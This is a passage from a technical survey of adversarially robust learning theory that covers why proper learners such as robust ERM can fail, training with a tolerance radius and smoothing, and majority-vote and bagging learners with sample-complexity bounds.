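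For a learner with m examples, we choose a distribution on block m. A classifier from another block is wrong at every centre of block m, so choosing one only increases the learner's error. The sample complexity of proper learning is therefore infinite.

The argument holds however the learner chooses its classifier from the class. In his thesis, Montasser points out that minimising a surrogate loss therefore fails too, as do penalising complexity and stopping early. An improper learner avoids this failure because only one classifier misclassifies each private point, so a majority vote of any three members of a block outputs 1 throughout that block's balls.

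The bound on clean risk still holds. The ordinary theorem applies to the joined class with d = 1, so the clean risk is at most the robust training loss plus 0.11 for 10,000 examples. Robust ERM does better than this bound guarantees. One training example rules out all the other blocks, and every classifier in the remaining block outputs 1 at each of that block's centres, so the classifier that robust ERM returns has clean risk 0 and its robust risk is all boundary risk.

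### Errors that fill part of the ball

In these classes an example fails because of a single point in its ball that random noise would almost never hit. One possible remedy is to count an example as an error only if the classifier mislabels more than a fraction f of the ball. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) analyses a bit-string class of this kind. The VC dimension of the loss class is at least m when f = 0, but it is 1 once f passes a small threshold.

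This works when the class is fixed first and f is then chosen large enough for it. In *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022) fix f first and then build a class for which f is too small. In each ball, all their classifiers answer 0 on a common region that fills exactly the fraction f. Small private patches of positive volume replace the private points. Mislabelling only the common region does not count as an error, but mislabelling a patch as well does. With f = 0.1 and m = 10, each patch takes up less than 0.09% of the ball, so a classifier mislabels either 10% of a ball or just over 10%. The counting arguments still apply, and d is still at most 1. For lp balls and every f below 1, proper learners fail with the same constants 1/8 and 1/7.

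The construction relies on the jump in the loss at f. A loss that rises gradually with the mislabelled fraction, for example from 0 at 10% to 1 at 20%, is almost the same at 10% and 10.09%. Raman and colleagues prove that for such losses ERM learns every class of finite VC dimension, with close to the usual number of examples. Their proof uses the Rademacher complexity, and the bound weakens as the loss gets steeper. Low loss of this kind is a weaker guarantee, though, because the classifier may still mislabel a few points in most balls, and a determined attacker can search for them.

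### Halfspaces with irregular perturbation sets

The classes so far combine strange classifiers with ordinary balls, whereas Bhattacharjee and colleagues combine ordinary classifiers with strange perturbation sets. Their class consists of the halfspaces, in two or more dimensions, whose boundary passes within a distance W of the origin, a limit they compare to the regularisation common in practice. Against balls of a fixed radius, D is at most p + 1 for this class and robust ERM works. The failure comes from the shape of the perturbation sets.

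For example, in the plane, a circle around the origin with radius slightly larger than W can be cut into three equal arcs. Every line within distance W of the origin crosses this circle, so every halfspace in the class labels some point on it 1. A line at distance exactly W can cut off a small piece that lies inside a single arc. Suppose three examples with label 0 each have a different arc as their perturbation set. Then every halfspace in the class errs on at least one example, and for each example some halfspace errs on that one alone, as with the three balls A, B and C. A proper learner that sees one example has an average robust risk of at least 1/4 on some distribution.

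For larger samples, Bhattacharjee and colleagues use 3m examples and cut the circle (or sphere) into one patch for every way of choosing m of them. The perturbation set of an example consists of all the patches whose group of m contains it. A halfspace that answers 1 anywhere in a patch errs on all m examples in that patch's group. For m = 5 there are 3,003 patches, and each perturbation set consists of 1,001 scattered patches. Giving each m its own sphere, with a different radius, makes the construction work for every sample size with a single family of perturbation sets. The constants are again 1/8 and 1/7.

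Bhattacharjee and colleagues call these perturbation sets combinatorial and unlikely to represent any practical kind of attack. The example also depends on the limit W, because without it the class would contain halfspaces that label the whole sphere 0 and have zero robust risk. Still, it shows that robust ERM can fail even for a simple class when the perturbation sets are arbitrary.

### An adversary who can move anywhere

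Robust learning can also be easy when d is infinite. Montasser and colleagues consider the class of all functions on an infinite set of inputs, and an adversary who may replace any input with any other. As with intervals at a radius that covers every input, only the two constant classifiers can have a robust loss below 1. If some classifier has zero robust risk, it is constant and all labels are the same, so the learner can choose the correct constant from a single example. Without an adversary, no sample size would be enough to learn this class.

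If the labels vary, the learner has to find out which label is more common. Returning the majority label of about 2,400 examples gives a robust risk within 0.05 of the best in the class with probability at least 95%. Learning is easy here because the adversary leaves no classifier in the class with a lower robust risk than always predicting the more common label. If the two labels are about equally common, even that best robust risk is near one half.

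Gourdeau notes that the robust loss class has VC dimension 1 whenever the perturbation set is the whole input space. She also proves that if inputs are strings of p bits and the adversary may flip up to p − 1 of them, the robust VC dimension is at most 2 for every class. Her definition compares the classifier with the true label at the perturbed point, but the limit of 2 also holds for the usual robust loss. A classifier with robust loss 0 on an example must be constant except perhaps at the one string that the adversary cannot reach from that example.

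Finite d is therefore sufficient for some learner to learn the class robustly, but not necessary. Montasser and colleagues looked for a condition that is both, and considered the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every combination while keeping each label constant over the input's whole perturbation set. This number must be finite for any learner to succeed, even an improper one. But finiteness is not sufficient, because they prove that the number can be 0 for a class that no learner can learn robustly.

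The following class shows how this can happen. Inputs come in infinitely many pairs, and the members of a pair have labels 0 and 1. The adversary can turn either member into a third input that the two share. Every classifier labels the members correctly, and the class contains every possible labelling of the shared inputs. So no classifier outputs 0 on all of a perturbation set that contains a member with label 1, or 1 on all of one that contains a member with label 0. The shared input's own perturbation set contains both members, so every classifier outputs both labels on it. Since no perturbation set is labelled 0 throughout by one classifier and 1 throughout by another, the candidate quantity is 0. But suppose that only one member of each pair occurs in the data. For a pair that is missing from the sample, the learner has to guess the label of the shared input, and it is wrong half the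 time. With far more pairs than examples, its robust risk is close to one half.

### How artificial the constructions are

The class of Montasser and colleagues leaves out the constant classifier 1, which would have zero robust risk on every distribution in the proof. Adding it does not make proper learning possible. Suppose we also add a distant example with label 0 and probability 1/4, and let every other classifier answer 0 throughout the ball around that example. The constant classifier then has robust risk 1/4, and the others still have an average robust risk of at least 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/16. The VC dimension d is still 1 for a fixed m and rises only to 2 in the joined class.

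The balls can also be close together, as long as each has a part that no other ball covers. In the plane with l-infinity radius 1, consider the squares centred at (0, 0), (0.1, −0.1), (0.2, −0.2) and so on. The upper right corner of each square lies outside all the others, so its private points can be placed near that corner. With smaller steps, any number of centres fits into a small region. The bound can therefore still fail in two or more dimensions when the data are restricted to a bounded region.

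The number of possible perturbations limits the sample sizes at which this failure can occur. For 32 by 32 colour images with eight-bit channels and a radius of 8/255, a ball contains at most 17^3,072 images. This is enough private points for samples of up to about 4,500 images, so there is a class of VC dimension 1 on such images for which every proper learner fails with that much data. With about 200,000 images or more, if some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, the finite-list bound implies that robust ERM reaches a robust risk below 1/8 with probability at least 95%.

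The difficulty also requires a complicated set of margin areas, the regions where some permitted perturbation changes a classifier's answer. In the 2019 class, for every group of m of the 3m centres, there is a classifier whose margin area contains exactly that group. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that a proper learner succeeds if some classifier has zero robust risk and the learner knows the exact probability of every margin area. All the labels in the construction are 1, so the learner lacks only information about which inputs occur. Unlabelled data can supply that information, but the margin areas of the joined class have infinite VC dimension, so no fixed amount of unlabelled data is enough for that class.

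Together, the lower bounds show that a finite d alone does not guarantee that robust ERM, or any other proper learner, succeeds. Assuming only that the perturbation sets are balls, or only that the classifiers are bounded halfspaces, is not enough either. A general guarantee has to restrict the class and the perturbation sets jointly, as the result for halfspaces and norm balls does, or limit the number of perturbations.

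Montasser and colleagues left open whether any class of neural networks that people use has such a gap between proper and improper learners. Fixed-size networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh activations have a finite D against l2 and l-infinity balls, so they cannot fail at every sample size as the joined class does. But the known upper bounds on their D are far too large to rule out a substantial gap at practical sample sizes.

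## Training at a larger radius than the one guaranteed

For some classes of VC dimension d = 1, no proper learner can learn robustly, even when the perturbation sets are ordinary balls. Every class of finite d becomes learnable from a moderate number of examples if we train against balls of radius (1+g)r, where g is the tolerance, and claim robustness only at radius r. With r = 8/255 and g = 0.25, for example, we train at radius 10/255. For some classes we also have to change the trained classifier slightly, which takes it outside the class.

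Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, proposed this goal because nobody knows the right radius exactly. A user who believes that small changes to an image should not change its label rarely has a reason to prefer 8/255 to 8.5/255. They therefore count a learner as successful if, with probability at least 1 − delta,

robust risk at r ≤ lowest robust risk in the class at (1+g)r + e.

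Robust risk cannot fall as the radius grows, so the benchmark on the right is at least as high as the one at radius r, which makes the goal easier to reach.

### The chain of inequalities

The proof uses a finite set of points in the enlarged ball around each input, called a net. The net loss of a classifier on an example is 1 if the classifier mislabels some point of the net, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that, for every classifier in the class and every example,

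loss at r ≤ net loss ≤ loss at (1+g)r.

The second inequality holds because the net lies inside the enlarged ball. The first requires a condition on the class, which we come to below. Now let the learner choose the classifier with the lowest robust training loss at radius (1+g)r, and let the best classifier be the one with the lowest robust risk at that radius. Then:

1. The chosen classifier's robust risk at r is at most its net risk.
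2. Its net risk is at most its net training loss plus e/2, by uniform convergence. This step works for every class of finite d, because for lists of k points the robust VC dimension is at most of order d log k.
3. Its net training loss is at most its robust training loss at (1+g)r.
4. That is at most the best classifier's robust training loss at (1+g)r, because the learner minimised this quantity.
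5. The best classifier's training loss is at most its robust risk at (1+g)r plus e/2, by Hoeffding's inequality for one classifier fixed in advance.

Uniform convergence can fail for the full ball, but the argument does not require it. The net appears only in the proof, so the learner never has to compute it.

Raman and colleagues state the argument for general losses and call it sandwich uniform convergence. If a loss with uniform convergence lies between two others, a learner can minimise the larger loss and get a guarantee on the smaller one. The ramp-loss bound for halfspaces was a case of this with g = 1, where the robust training loss at radius 16/255 gave a bound on the robust risk at 8/255.

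### Classes without isolated errors

The condition behind the first inequality comes from Bhattacharjee and colleagues. A class is regular at scale a if, for every classifier in it, each input lies in some ball of radius a on which the classifier gives a single label. The input need not be the centre of that ball.

Suppose the class is regular at scale gr, and every point of the enlarged ball is within gr of a net point. If a classifier errs at some z within r of x, then z lies in a ball of radius gr on which the classifier gives the same wrong label. The centre of that ball is within gr of z, so it lies in the enlarged ball around x, and some net point is within gr of the centre. That net point is in the ball of wrong labels, so the net loss is 1.

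For example, let the input be 2 with label 0, r = 0.5 and g = 0.2. The enlarged ball runs from 1.4 to 2.6, and the seven points 1.4, 1.6, …, 2.6 form a net. Consider a classifier that outputs 1 from 2.45 to 2.65 and 0 elsewhere. Inside the original ball, it errs only between 2.45 and 2.5, where there is no net point. The error is still detected on the net because the classifier also mislabels 2.6.

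A classifier that outputs 1 only at the point 2.03 is not regular, and the first step of the chain fails for it because its robust loss at r is 1 but its net loss is 0. As with the earlier grids, for every finer net there is a classifier of this kind with the same two losses.

Halfspaces are regular at every scale. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove regularity for classifiers with smooth boundaries. If every point within distance a of the boundary has a single nearest boundary point, the classifier is regular at scale a/2. Sharp corners violate regularity, since no disc inside a square contains the square's corner. Boxes are therefore not regular under the l2 norm, and ReLU networks, whose boundaries consist of flat pieces, are generally not regular either. A right-angled corner in the plane causes little difficulty, however, because the net argument still works, with a slightly finer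 net, if the ball of wrong labels lies close to the error instead of containing it.

Slack does not help for halfspaces and ordinary balls, since the robust VC dimension D is already p + 1, but it does help with irregular perturbation sets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues enlarge each set by adding every point within some distance s of it, and prove that a version of robust ERM then learns bounded halfspaces for any perturbation sets. Their counterexample without slack uses patches on a sphere that become narrower as the sample grows. Once the patches are narrower than s, the enlarged sets extend into neighbouring patches, and the halfspace with zero robust risk no longer has zero risk on the enlarged sets.

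Their version of robust ERM draws the extra radius at random between nearly 0 and s, because their proof compares two training radii that differ by a tiny amount, and the lowest training loss could jump between them. This loss can rise by at most 1 in total, so a random radius is unlikely to fall on a large jump. The chain above uses the whole slack at once, so it needs no random draw.

Raman and colleagues show that the condition can also apply to transformations such as rotations. Suppose the adversary may rotate an image by up to 10 degrees, we train with rotations of up to 11 degrees, and each label a classifier gives as the image turns persists for at least 2 degrees. The eleven angles from −10 to 10 in steps of 2 then form a net, however many pixels the image has.

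### Smoothing the trained classifier

For a class that is not regular, we can remove isolated errors after training. The smoothed version of a classifier gives each input the majority label within radius gr of it. Smoothing the classifier that outputs 1 only at 2.03 gives one that outputs 0 everywhere.

In 2022 Ashtiani and colleagues analysed a method close to one that practitioners use. For each training example, the learner draws one random point from the enlarged ball, runs ordinary ERM on these points and smooths the result. If some classifier in the class has zero robust risk at (1+g)r, the number of examples this takes is of order

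(d + log(1/delta)) / e × (1 + 1/g)^p.

The factor exponential in the input dimension p comes from comparing volumes. A ball of radius gr fills a share (g/(1+g))^p of the enlarged ball, about one part in 26 billion for p = 10 and g = 0.1. To keep errors below a third of every small ball, the learner has to keep them below (1/3)(g/(1+g))^p of the whole enlarged ball.

If the training radius is no larger than the guaranteed radius, the method can fail even for thresholds. Suppose half the examples are at −1 with label 0 and half are at 1 with label 1, and the adversary may move each by any distance less than 1. Only the threshold 0 has zero robust risk, and ordinary ERM on random points returns exactly 0 with probability zero. If we claim robustness only at radius 0.8, any threshold between −0.2 and 0.2 is good enough. With 100 examples, every threshold that fits the random points lies in that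 range with probability about 99%.

A second learner from the same paper replaces the exponential factor with a linear one. It uses boosting, which trains many classifiers on reweighted data and takes their majority vote. The error of the vote falls exponentially with the number of rounds, so the number of rounds needs to grow only linearly with p. By their formula, 10,000 examples with p = 10 and g = 0.1 require about 630 rounds. The learner then smooths the vote. Its sample size is of order d p log(1 + 1/g) / e², up to logarithmic factors, and no classifier in the class has to be perfectly robust. The output is a smoothed majority vote, which is far from proper. (Majority votes can now do without slack altogether, by the 2026 result of Hanneke and Shaeiri.)

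In 2025 Ashtiani and colleagues found that the boosting is unnecessary. Their learner runs robust ERM at radius (1+g)r and smooths the resulting classifier. If the smoothed classifier errs at some z within r of x, the original errs on at least half of the ball of radius gr around z, and therefore on at least a fraction (1/2)(g/(1+g))^p of the enlarged ball around x. By VC theory, there is a finite list of points in the enlarged ball that contains a point from every error region of at least that size, for all classifiers in the class at once. The list's length k is of order d (1+1/g)^p, up to a logarithmic factor, so log k is of order log d + p log(1+1/g).

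They prove this when some classifier has zero robust risk at the larger radius, and use a modified learner for the agnostic case. The modification seems unnecessary, because the five-step chain does not assume that such a classifier exists. The chain gives the same guarantee for the original learner in the agnostic case, with e² in place of e in the sample size.

Another of their learners covers the space with a grid, runs robust ERM on the grid points in each enlarged ball, and then gives every input the label of its nearest grid point. They describe both learners as almost proper, because each outputs a member of the class with its boundary moved slightly.

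### Why the last step cannot always stay inside the class

Training at a larger radius does not by itself make proper learning possible. In the earlier bit-string class with centres 0 and 10, every private error lies within 0.7 of a centre, so a classifier's robust loss on each centre is the same at radius 1 and at radius 1.2.

Ashtiani and colleagues extend this to every radius at once. They place n centres on a line, far enough apart that the enlarged balls do not overlap, and label them all 0. Each classifier has its own prime number q and its own group of n/2 centres. For each centre c in its group, the classifier outputs 1 at the points c + r/q, c + r/q², c + r/q³ and so on, and it outputs 0 everywhere else. These errors come arbitrarily close to c, so every ball of positive radius around c contains some of them. Powers of different primes are never equal, so no two classifiers share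 an error, and d = 1.

The distribution is uniform over n/2 of the centres, and the classifier whose group is the other half has zero robust risk even at (1+g)r. A proper learner that sees n/4 examples cannot identify that classifier. At least 3n/4 centres remain unseen, and at least a third of these are in the distribution's support, so by the earlier counting argument the learner's average robust risk is at least 1/3. Proper learners therefore fail at every sample size on the class formed by joining these classes for all n, in every dimension and for any upper limit on g. Smoothing fixes any of these classifiers because their errors have zero volume.

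### What a smaller tolerance costs

The table lists the sample sizes for balls of radius r in p dimensions. It omits constants and the additive log(1/delta) terms. Every row except the third also omits some other logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Condition | Output | Sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random points, then smoothing (Ashtiani and colleagues, 2022) | zero robust risk possible at (1+g)r | smoothed member of the class | d (1+1/g)^p / e |
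| Boosting, then smoothing (same paper) | none | smoothed majority vote | d p log(1+1/g) / e² |
| Robust ERM at a random larger radius (Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) | regular class | member of the class | d p log(p/(g e delta)) / e² |
| Robust ERM, then smoothing (Ashtiani and colleagues, 2025) | zero robust risk possible at (1+g)r | smoothed member of the class | d (log d + p log(1+1/g)) / e |
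| Robust ERM on a grid, then rounding (same paper) | none | rounded member of the class | d p (log(1+1/g) + log p) / e² |

For irregular perturbation sets, the logarithm in the third row becomes log(p Diam/(s e delta)), where Diam is the largest diameter of a perturbation set and s is the slack measured as a distance. For balls, Diam is 2r and s is gr, so their ratio is 2/g. That row also assumes that the learner can run robust ERM over the enlarged sets. If it can only draw random points from the sets, Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove it may need on the order of (Diam/s)^p draws.

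To see how halving g changes the number of examples needed, take a regular class with d = 20 on inputs with ten measurements. A standard covering bound gives a net of k points, where k is at most (3 + 2/g)^10. Putting this bound into the earlier formula for finite lists gives a number of examples that is enough to guarantee, with probability 95%, that every classifier's robust risk at r is at most its robust training loss at (1+g)r plus 0.1. The last column gives the factor (1+1/g)^10 from the first row of the previous table.

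| g | Points in the net | Examples needed | Factor for random points and smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 × 10^11 | 606,000 | 6 × 10^7 |
| 0.1 | 4.1 × 10^13 | 700,000 | 2.6 × 10^10 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 × 10^16 | 802,000 | 1.7 × 10^13 |

Each halving multiplies the size of the net by several hundred but adds only about 100,000 examples, because the bound depends on the logarithm of k. The same formula gives 176,000 examples without an adversary and 218,000 with the eleven rotation angles.

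The bounds still require too many images to be useful for photographs. With an l-infinity radius of 8/255 and g = 0.1, the net needs 11 values for each of the 3,072 channels of a 32 by 32 image. A gap of 0.1 then requires about 5.9 million images even for d = 1, compared with seven million under the bound that lists all eight-bit perturbations. For the ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons, the tolerant bound requires about 40 times as many images as the corner-counting bound, which doesn't require a larger training radius.

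### Ignoring a small share of the ball

The training requirement and the guarantee can also differ in the share of the ball that a classifier may mislabel. In the earlier result, proper learning can still be impossible when errors that fill at most a share f of the ball are ignored, but that result uses the same f for training and for the guarantee.

Raman and colleagues separate the two. The learner minimises the loss that counts an error above a share f₀, and the guarantee covers a larger share f. Between these two losses lies a ramp that rises from 0 at f₀ to 1 at f, and the ramp has uniform convergence for every class of finite d. By the sandwich argument, ERM then succeeds with a number of examples of order

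( d log(1/((f − f₀)e)) / (f − f₀)² + log(1/delta) ) / e².

The extreme case is ordinary robust ERM, which counts an example as an error if the classifier mislabels any point in its ball. It gives a guarantee for any share f > 0, with f in place of f − f₀, and training does not require knowing which probability distribution over the ball defines the share. The bound does not depend on p or require any regularity condition. With d = 20 and a million examples, a Rademacher calculation gives 95% confidence that the probability of mislabelling more than a quarter of the ball is at most the robust training loss plus 0.09. This applies even to the classes on which every proper learner fails. On those classes, robust ERM returns a classifier whose errors have zero volume in the ball, so an attacker can find them but random noise will almost never hit them.

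The doctoral thesis *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* calls the share-based goal probabilistic robustness. For every threshold f₁ up to 0.3, it constructs a class for which full robustness takes on the order of log(1/f₁) / e² examples, while robustness to all but a share f ≥ f₁ takes on the order of 1/e², as ordinary learning does. The class is a version of the earlier bit-string class with about log₂(1/f₁) + 1 balls, so for f₁ = 0.001, moving from full to probabilistic robustness lowers the VC dimension of the loss class from at least 11 to 1. Because the class is specially built for each threshold, the result does not contradict the failure for a fixed f.

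In high dimensions, ignoring even 1% of the ball weakens the guarantee considerably. A random perturbation from an l2 ball of radius r moves an input towards a halfspace's boundary by only about r/√p, whereas an attacker can move it by r. For p = 3,072, a halfspace mislabels at most 1% of the ball around any correctly labelled input that is at least 0.042r from its boundary. The same calculation explains the thesis's result for linear classifiers on two Gaussian clouds. The gap between the lowest probabilistically robust risk and the lowest clean risk shrinks like 1/√p for every positive f up to 1/2, but does not vanish at f = 0. The trade-off with accuracy disappears as p grows because random perturbations hardly move the score, so the result offers little protection against an attacker who chooses the direction.

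### Choosing the training radius

A larger training radius raises the benchmark, which is the lowest robust risk at that radius. In the earlier example on the line, with negatives up to 0.4 and positives from 0.6, the threshold 0.5 has robust risk 0 at r = 0.1. The lowest robust risk is 0.025 at radius 0.11 (g = 0.1), 0.05 at 0.12 (g = 0.2) and 0.25 at 0.2 (g = 1). Training at a larger radius can also produce a worse classifier. At radius 0.2 all thresholds from 0.4 to 0.6 have the same robust risk, so a learner may pick 0.4, which has a robust risk of 0.125 at radius 0.1.

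For thresholds, and for halfspaces with norm balls, D is small at every radius, so the theory gives no reason to train beyond r. For classes that may contain isolated errors, the theory supports choosing a small g, because halving g roughly halves the rise in the benchmark in this example and requires only about 15% more data in the ten-dimensional example. The trained classifier must then be smoothed, and the guarantee applies only to the smoothed version.

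None of these theorems gives the best g for a particular dataset. A user with enough data can train at several radii and compare the resulting classifiers at radius r on held-out examples. By the union bound, about 1,200 held-out examples are enough to estimate the robust risks of ten classifiers to within 0.05 with probability 95%, whatever their class. This works only if the user can compute the exact robust loss at r. If the user estimates the loss with an attack instead, a classifier may appear best only because the attack misses more of its adversarial examples.

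## Majority votes over robustly trained classifiers

Slack makes every class of finite VC dimension d learnable, but the learner is then compared with the best classifier at a larger radius. A majority vote over several robustly trained classifiers needs no slack. Such votes learn every class of finite d against every perturbation set, by a 2019 theorem, and two 2026 papers prove that the votes need at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning.

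A majority vote succeeds on the bit-string class because no two classifiers share a private error. Classifiers in an arbitrary class can share errors, so the proofs have to bound how often at least half of the voting classifiers err at the same point.

### The dual VC dimension

The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the classifiers can label in every possible way. The dual VC dimension, written d*, reverses the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every possible pattern of answers occurs on some input.

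The intervals 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 classify the inputs 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 5 as (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so d* is at least 2 for intervals. Three intervals have six endpoints, which cut the line into at most seven pieces, so they cannot produce all eight patterns and d* is 2. For halfspaces in p dimensions d* is p, because m hyperplanes can cut the space into 2^m pieces only if m is at most p.

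For any class of VC dimension d, the dual VC dimension d* is less than 2^(d+1), as Patrice Assouad proved in 1983. If the inputs produced every pattern on some 2^(d+1) classifiers, we could name each classifier with a different string of d + 1 bits. For each position, some input would then make every classifier output the bit at that position in its name. On these d + 1 inputs the classifiers would produce all 2^(d+1) patterns, which contradicts a VC dimension of d. Some classes reach d* = 2^(d+1) − 1, so d* can be 2,047 when d = 10. For networks with sign activations, d* is at most polynomial in d.

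### The learner of 2019

Montasser and colleagues looked for a majority vote that makes no robust errors on the training sample and depends on only a few of the training examples. They assume that some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, and their learner works in four steps.

1. It runs robust ERM on every subset of the sample of a certain size, which is of order d. The results are the candidates for the vote.
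2. It replaces each training example by its whole perturbation set. This usually gives infinitely many points, but points on which every candidate behaves alike are interchangeable, and the learner keeps one of each kind. With M candidates, the Sauer-Shelah lemma limits the number of kinds to (2.718M/d*)^(d*).
3. It runs boosting on these points. Each round picks a candidate that errs on less than a third of the total weight, then raises the weights of the points that this candidate mislabels. In the end at least 5/9 of the chosen candidates are right at every point.
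4. It draws a random selection of the chosen candidates, of order d* in number. For a suitable draw, the share of correct votes falls by less than 1/18 at every point at once, so the majority stays right.

Step 3 requires a suitable candidate in every round. By ordinary VC theory, for any weights there is a set of order d points such that every classifier that is correct on all of them errs on less than a third of the weight. Each of these points is a perturbation of some training example. Robust ERM on those examples returns a classifier that is correct on all their perturbations, including these points.

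The final vote depends on c training examples, where c is of order d × d*. This is enough to bound its robust risk. Suppose that someone names in advance which c positions in the sample the learner will use, and in which order. The other n − c examples are then fresh data for the resulting vote, and if its robust risk exceeds e, it errs on none of them with probability at most exp(−(n − c)e). There are at most n^c ways to name the positions, so with probability at least 1 − delta the robust risk is at most

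(c ln n + ln(1/delta)) / (n − c).

The argument, known as sample compression, does not require counting the patterns of the robust loss class, so it holds even if the robust VC dimension D is infinite.

The drawback is the factor d* in the sample size. For halfspaces on ten measurements, c is about 110, and reaching a robust risk of 0.05 takes about 22,000 examples if we set the unstated constants to 1. For a class with d = 10 and d* = 2,047, the same calculation gives 6.4 million. The learner also has to run robust ERM on the order of n^d times, which is 10^30 for 1,000 examples and d = 10. If no classifier in the class is perfect, the learner first finds the largest part of the sample that some classifier labels without robust errors, then boosts on that part. The sample size is then of order d × d* / e², up to logarithmic factors.

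### Which pairs of class and perturbation set are learnable

A finite VC dimension d is sufficient for a majority vote to succeed, but the example of an adversary who can move any point anywhere shows that it is not necessary. In *Adversarially Robust Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022) give a necessary and sufficient condition that depends jointly on the class and the perturbation sets.

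They first showed that the learner of 2019 can miss easy problems. Suppose that inputs come in pairs, one with label 1 and one with label 0, and that each pair has a third input that the adversary can reach from only one of the two. The class contains every possible labelling of the third inputs. A learner that knows all the perturbation sets can give each third input the label of the member it comes from, and has robust risk zero without any data. But the 2019 learner, like adversarial training, uses only the perturbation sets of its training examples. For a pair that is missing from the sample it has to guess. With 3n equally likely pairs and n examples, the average robust risk of any such learner is at least 1/6 for some choice of perturbation sets. (Here d is infinite, so the 2019 theorem does not apply.)

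Their own learner resolves conflicts between possible data sets. Two data sets conflict when they share all but one example, and the two versions of that example have opposite labels and perturbation sets with a common point z. If the adversary presents z, the learner has to choose one version. They draw a graph whose nodes are all the data sets of a given size that some classifier labels without robust errors, and whose edges are the conflicts. A learner corresponds to a choice of direction for each edge, which decides which data set wins the conflict. The number of examples on which a data set loses a conflict bounds the number that the learner gets wrong when it predicts each example after training on the others.

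The best choice of directions minimises this number for the worst data set. With 2n − 1 examples, the resulting learner has a worst-case average robust risk at most four times that of any other learner with n examples. The graph covers every possible data set, so the learner is a theoretical benchmark and not a practical algorithm.

The graph also defines a dimension, the largest data set size n for which, on some finite part of the graph, every choice of directions leaves some data set losing on at least n/3 of its examples. A class is robustly learnable with given perturbation sets exactly when this dimension is finite, and the sample size is then the dimension divided by e, up to logarithmic factors. Montasser and colleagues conjectured in 2022 that the dimension never exceeds a constant times d, but they could prove only a bound of order d × d*.

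### Bagging

In August 2026 Montasser confirmed the conjecture with a much simpler learner. It uses bagging, Leo Breiman's 1996 method of training many classifiers on random resamples of the data and taking their majority vote.

The analysis compares two error probabilities for a classifier obtained by running robust ERM on a random sample. The first is the probability that the classifier errs somewhere in the ball around a fresh example. In the classes on which proper learners fail, this probability need not shrink however large the sample is. The second is the probability that the classifier errs at a particular point of the ball, fixed before the sample is drawn. The value of this second probability at the worst point, which we call a, is small for most examples.

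The proof fixes one point in each perturbation set in advance. A classifier's error at the chosen point is then an ordinary 0/1 loss, and the class of these losses has VC dimension at most d. Robust ERM makes no such errors on its own training examples, so ordinary VC theory applies. This holds for every choice of points, including the point with the largest a in each perturbation set. The average of a² over the distribution is then at most a constant times d/n, so a can exceed one half on only a fraction of examples of order d/n.

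A learner has one sample and not many, so it resamples. Each round picks a number t at random between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t, and runs robust ERM on them. If some classifier in the class has zero robust risk, then with probability at least 1 − delta the majority vote has robust risk at most a constant times

(d + ln(1/delta)) / n.

The vote needs on the order of d* + ln(1/delta) rounds. These rounds do not depend on one another, so they can run in parallel, whereas boosting must run its rounds in sequence.

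### The proof with random halves of the sample

Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the same rate independently and published in September. Their learner keeps each training example with probability 1/2 instead of sampling with replacement, and their proof for the case with a perfect classifier uses only counting.

Suppose some classifier in the class makes no robust errors on n given examples. For each of the 2^n subsets of these examples, including the empty one, robust ERM returns one classifier by a fixed rule that ignores the order of the examples. The majority vote outputs 1 at a point if at least half of the 2^n classifiers do.

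We remove each example in turn, form the vote from the other n − 1 and test it on the removed one. Let q be the number of tests in which the vote makes a robust error. The claim is that q is at most 60d for every n.

In each failed test, the vote errs at some point in the example's perturbation set, and we call one such point the example's witness. A classifier whose training subset contains the example is right at the witness, because it makes no robust errors on its subset. At least half of the classifiers whose subsets omit the example are wrong at the witness, because the failed vote was taken over exactly these classifiers.

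**The first count.** Half of all subsets omit a given failed example, so at least a quarter of the 2^n classifiers err at its witness. Adding over all q witnesses, the classifiers err at q/4 witnesses or more on average. Let s be the share of classifiers that err at q/5 witnesses or more. These err at no more than q witnesses and the others at fewer than q/5, so

q/4 ≤ s × q + (1 − s) × q/5.

Solving for s gives at least 1/16. At least 2^n/16 subsets therefore lead to a classifier with many errors.

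**The second count.** Write G for the ordinary growth function of the class. The classifiers can label the q witnesses in at most G(q) ways, so they show at most G(q) patterns of errors there. Among the 2^n/16 subsets, some single pattern must come from at least 2^n / (16 G(q)) of them. This pattern has at least q/5 errors. Every subset that leads to it omits all the examples at whose witnesses the errors occur, since otherwise the classifier would be right there. All these subsets thus omit the same q/5 or more examples, and at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets can do so. Comparing the two numbers gives

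2^(q/5) ≤ 16 G(q).

The left side grows exponentially in q, while the Sauer-Shelah lemma limits G(q) to (2.718q/d)^d once q is at least d. Writing u for q/d, taking the d-th root of both sides and using 16^(1/d) ≤ 16 gives 2^(u/5) ≤ 43.5u. At u = 60 the left side is 4,096 and the right side about 2,610, and beyond that the left side grows faster, so q is below 60d. As d increases, the factor 16^(1/d) approaches 1 and the bound becomes smaller, about 35d at d = 10.

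To bound the robust risk using q, we draw n + 1 examples and treat the last one as new. All orders of the examples are equally likely, so the vote built from the other n fails on the last one with probability at most 60d/(n + 1). With d = 10 and 10,000 examples, the average robust risk is at most 0.06, or 0.035 with the sharper constant.

### Why the ordinary growth function is enough

In a proof by uniform convergence, each classifier has its own worst point in each ball, so the q examples can involve as many different points as there are classifiers. The ordinary growth function therefore does not limit the number of patterns of robust losses. In the bit-string class, all 2^q patterns occur. If we replace G(q) with 2^q in the inequality above, it holds for every q, so it gives no bound.

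We take the witnesses from the errors of the vote and fix them before looking at any individual classifier. We then evaluate every classifier on the same q fixed points, where a robust error is an ordinary error. The proof uses nothing else about the perturbation sets, so they can be infinite, irregular and different for every input.

This also shows why the theorem covers the vote and not its members. Each member may err elsewhere in each of the q balls, at points where most of the others are right. If a classifier makes robust errors on ten examples in the sample, robust ERM can return it only for the one subset in 1,024 that omits all ten. Errors that most other members don't share therefore have little effect on the vote.

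### From the average to high probability

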